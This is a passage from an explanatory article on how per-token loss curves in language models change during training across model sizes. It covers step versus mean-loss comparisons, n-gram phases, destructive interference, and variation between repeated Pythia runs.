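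A usable result, with invented numbers, might read: "Of 1 million held-out tokens, 30% had their loss fall by at least 0.5 nats between steps 10,000 and 1 million. For 20% of those, the loss went from 10% to 90% of that fall within 50,000 steps, compared with 2% of simulated gradual curves. Checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart." A reader could work out from this that about 6% of all tokens passed the rule, and could repeat the count on another model.

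## How the curves and the counts change with model size

A larger model lowers its mean loss in fewer steps than a small one, so its loss on single tokens also drops in fewer steps. The same rule for identifying abrupt drops could therefore give different counts for the two models, even if they learned every token in the same way. The result of the comparison also depends on whether researchers match models by training step or by mean loss.

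### The same step or the same loss

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained six models with 14 million to 472 million parameters on the same collection of text. Each run lasted 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens, with a constant learning rate after the first 2,000 steps. The larger models had lower loss almost from the start. After 32 steps, the 37-million-parameter model's loss was 0.76 nats below that of the 14-million-parameter model.

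Suppose that in every model, the loss on a certain token drops while the mean loss falls from 3.1 to 3.0 nats. The table shows when this would happen in two of the models, according to the curves Mircea and colleagues fitted to the mean loss.

| Model | Mean loss at step 20,000 | Mean loss reaches 3.1 | Mean loss reaches 3.0 | Share of the run in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144M | 3.17 nats | step 47,000 | step 195,000 | 56% |
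| 472M | 3.01 nats | step 10,000 | step 21,000 | 4% |

At step 20,000, the token's loss has not begun to drop in the smaller model and has almost finished dropping in the larger one. If a drop counts as abrupt only when it takes less than 5% of the run, the token's drop is gradual in the smaller model and abrupt in the larger one. The two curves would be identical if plotted against mean loss instead of training step. The step numbers are rough because the mean loss falls so slowly that a small error in the fit shifts them by many steps, but not by enough to close the gap between the two models.

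The speed of a token's fall is the product of two rates:

fall per step = (token's fall per nat of mean loss) × (fall in the mean per step)

Model size could change how fast the mean loss falls per step or how fast a token's loss changes relative to the mean. Comparing counts at equal mean loss isolates the second effect, which counts at equal steps mix with the first. Xia and colleagues found that most groups of tokens had about the same perplexity in OPT models of different sizes once the models' validation perplexity matched. If single tokens behaved the same way, larger models would have a greater number of abrupt curves per step wherever their mean loss fell faster, but about the same number per nat of mean loss.

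A drawback of comparing models at equal loss is that they can be at very different stages of training. The 14-million-parameter model finished its run at a mean loss of 3.88 nats. The 472-million-parameter model passed that level around step 1,600, while its learning rate was still rising.

Models with equal mean loss can also differ in ability. Mircea and colleagues compared published results for two OLMo models on several standard tests. At the same mean loss, the 1-billion-parameter model well into training usually scored better than the 7-billion-parameter model early in training. They suggest that improvements in loss generalize better when they come later in training. Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which was still rising for the larger model during its first 5,000 steps, a period that covers much of the early stage compared.

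### From word frequency to longer phrases

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, James Michaelov, Roger Levy and Benjamin Bergen looked for regularities that hold at every model size. They analyzed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models included transformers and small Mamba and RWKV models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They tested the models on over 110,000 English words in sentences that were not in the training data.

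For each checkpoint, they predicted every word's log-probability (the negative of its loss) from a weighted sum of the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its semantic similarity to the context. They measured similarity with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways.

This simple formula fit best early in training, when the models were predicting mostly from frequency. At its peak it explained between 86% and 98% of the variance among words, depending on the model. The fit then got worse, especially for the largest models, although after the first steps it never dropped below 50%.

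The weights in the formula changed in the same order in every model. The weights on frequency and similarity rose first. Then the weight on frequency fell while the weight on 5-gram probability rose. After that, all three changed slowly. The models' predictions also correlated most strongly with 1-gram probabilities at first, then with those of longer and longer n-grams, as Chang and colleagues had seen at one model size.

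Model size mainly affected how far the weights moved from frequency toward 5-gram probability, with larger models moving further. Its effect on timing was less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two models built like GPT-2 went through them later than the smaller one.

The rises in loss that such shifts cause can differ between model sizes. Suppose a word has a surprisal of 7 bits based on its frequency alone but 12 bits based on the four words before it, and that two models both start by relying entirely on frequency.

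| Model | Final weight on frequency | Final weight on 5-grams | Final surprisal | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9 bits | 2 bits |
| Large | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11 bits | 4 bits |

If forgetting means a rise of more than 2.5 bits, only the large model forgets this word, although both models make the same kind of change. The large model may later recover by using clues that the formula doesn't include. This may have happened with some of the tokens whose loss rose and then fell in larger OPT models, but no one has checked those tokens' n-gram probabilities.

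Whether such changes count as abrupt depends heavily on the training-step axis. The Pythia models that Fehlauer and colleagues compared began to use context between about step 256 and step 2,000. That period takes up 1.2% of a linear axis covering the full run, but 17% of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. A count over the whole run on a linear axis could therefore class many of these early changes as abrupt at every model size, but a count that starts at step 10,000 would exclude them.

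The n-gram phases explain less about the drops in loss later in training, when the three weights hardly change. Wang and colleagues plotted tokens with clear drops at all stages of a run, and something other than a general shift between n-gram orders must cause the late drops.

A formula that fits well across words can still miss sudden changes in single tokens. If losses vary among words with a standard deviation of 3 nats, a formula that explains 98% of the variance still has a typical error of 0.42 nats. If it explains 50%, the typical error is 2.1 nats, more than twice the median drop that Wang and colleagues measured. Michaelov and colleagues fitted the formula to all words at one checkpoint at a time and did not sort the curves of single words by shape, so their results don't show how many tokens change abruptly.

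### When improvements on some tokens cancel out

The mean loss falls slowly late in training partly because rises on some tokens offset falls on others. Mircea and colleagues call this offsetting zero-sum learning and argue that it is the main reason progress slows. On logarithmic axes, each of their mean loss curves looked like two straight lines that met at a point between about steps 4,600 and 6,000, after which the loss fell far more slowly.

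They measured the offsetting on held-out tokens with a score they call destructive interference:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

Here Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss on token *i* between step *t* and step 2*t*. D is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction, and 1 if the rises exactly cancel the falls. The absolute change in the mean loss is M × (1 − D), where M is the average absolute change in the tokens' losses. Here is an example with four invented tokens.

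| | Early change in loss | Later change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | −1.0 nats | −0.55 nats |
| Token 2 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Token 3 | +0.3 | +0.50 |
| Token 4 | +0.2 | +0.45 |
| Average size of change (M) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interference (D) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Change in the mean | −0.25 | −0.025 |

The token losses change just as much in the later period, but the mean loss falls only a tenth as fast. In the real models, D (interference) rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 around the bend, and M (the size of the changes) fell from about 0.75 to 0.5. The greater interference slows the fall in mean loss by a factor of 10, and the smaller changes slow it by another factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 15.

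This breakdown is exact, but a high D doesn't show that the model had to get worse at some tokens to improve on others. Suppose the true loss on every token fell by 0.025 nats between two checkpoints, and each measured loss had independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.44 nats. M would then be 0.5 and D would be 0.95, as in the later column, even though no token's true loss had risen.

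Checks by Mircea and colleagues suggest that temporary fluctuations affect D. When they switched from closely spaced checkpoints to ones ten times further apart, D dropped abruptly. Such a drop would be expected if many of the changes soon reversed, because a longer gap lets lasting improvements accumulate but does not make random fluctuations much larger. They conclude instead that their main results understate interference because their checkpoints were far apart.

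They also examined the gradients for different tokens, which increasingly opposed each other as training neared the bend. These opposing gradients are better evidence of competition between tokens than the changes in loss, but some competition is unavoidable. In the earlier example of "coffee" and "tea", a model that has learned the true probabilities can't lower its loss on one word without raising it on the other. Across many such texts the gradients would cancel completely, because the model has already found the best prediction.

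After the bend, larger models had less interference and their mean loss fell faster. Mircea and colleagues found that larger models had more weights on which the gradients for different tokens agreed, even though the gradients opposed each other more per weight on average. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to improve on many tokens at once. The evidence on interference covers only models of up to 472 million parameters, because the OLMo models had too few early checkpoints.

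The optimizer also affects interference. In a separate test with a 144-million-parameter model, an optimizer called AdEMAMix usually gave lower interference after the bend than AdamW, the standard one. Comparisons between model sizes should therefore use the same optimizer throughout.

Lower interference does not necessarily mean that fewer tokens have rising losses, because D depends on the total rise and fall in nats. Among 1,000 tokens, D is 0.95 if the loss rises by 0.5 nats on 475 tokens and falls by 0.5 on the other 525. It is also 0.95 if the loss rises on only 50 tokens, by 4.75 nats each, and falls by about 0.28 on the other 950. D also doesn't show how abrupt these changes are, since each measurement compares only the start and end of an interval in which training doubles in length.

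### How well repeated runs agree at each size

A difference between two model sizes could also come from variation between training runs. Most comparisons across sizes, including those of OPT models and of sharp gains in Pythia, used one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten per size.

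They compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward. If the four answer options were chosen equally often, two runs gave the same answer to about 78% of questions at the peak and 63% later. The researchers think the models may all have started by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

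Overall accuracy was much more consistent from run to run than individual answers were. Two runs can get the same number of questions right but differ in which ones, and they could also have the same number of abrupt tokens but differ in which tokens those are. If 20% of tokens were abrupt in each of two runs and the two sets were independent, only about 4% would be abrupt in both.

Larger models were not always more consistent. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had spikes in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. van der Wal and colleagues also divided each run into stages using statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. The table shows when runs left the first stage, with the standard deviation between runs, and excludes the two runs with loss spikes.

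| Model | End of the first stage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | step 5,000 | 700 steps |
| 31M | step 7,000 | 700 |
| 70M | step 6,000 | 600 |
| 160M | step 2,000 | 0 |
| 410M | step 18,000 | 22,600 |

Comparing one run of each size can be misleading, because the 410-million-parameter model might appear to change much later than the 160-million one or at about the same time, depending on the run. These stages describe the weights and may not match changes in the loss on particular tokens.

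In their predicted probabilities, however, runs of the larger models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied grew more alike late in training, even though the five runs at 410 million parameters, taken from the same ten, included one of the two unusual ones. The runs converged most on tokens whose surprisal ended below 1 bit, and more on function words such as "the" and "of" than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Larger models predict more tokens with near certainty, which could partly explain why their runs agree more overall.

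None of this measures whether abrupt changes in a token's loss recur across runs more reliably in larger models. Chang and colleagues measured how consistently rises in loss recur, but only for a model with 124 million parameters.

### One rule at several sizes

No published study appears to have used a single criterion for abrupt changes in loss to follow the same tokens throughout training at several model sizes. Wang and colleagues come close with their sweep of 60 runs, but their curves show the model size at which a token improves, not how quickly it improves during training at each size.

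The material for such a study is already public. Each PolyPythias run has 154 checkpoints. From step 1,000 onward they are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run, which is close enough to test a limit of 5% of training but not one much below 1%. All the runs use the same number of steps and tokens per step, so checkpoints at the same step were trained on the same amount of text. Single runs with the same checkpoint schedule are available for models of up to 12 billion parameters.

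The count would need to cover the same tokens at every size and measure each drop in both training steps and nats of mean loss. If larger models had more abrupt tokens by step but the same share by mean loss, they would probably be learning in much the same way, only faster. If the shares also differed by mean loss, size would be changing the shape of the curves. The ten runs at each of the smaller sizes would show how large a difference chance could plausibly produce.

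Tokens that only the larger models learn would need separate treatment. In the runs by Mircea and colleagues, the mean loss ended at 2.99 nats for the 144-million-parameter model and 2.80 for the 472-million-parameter model. A token whose loss drops when the mean is near 2.9 would have a drop to classify only in the larger model. Including such tokens would raise the larger model's count even if every token that both models learned had the same curve in both.
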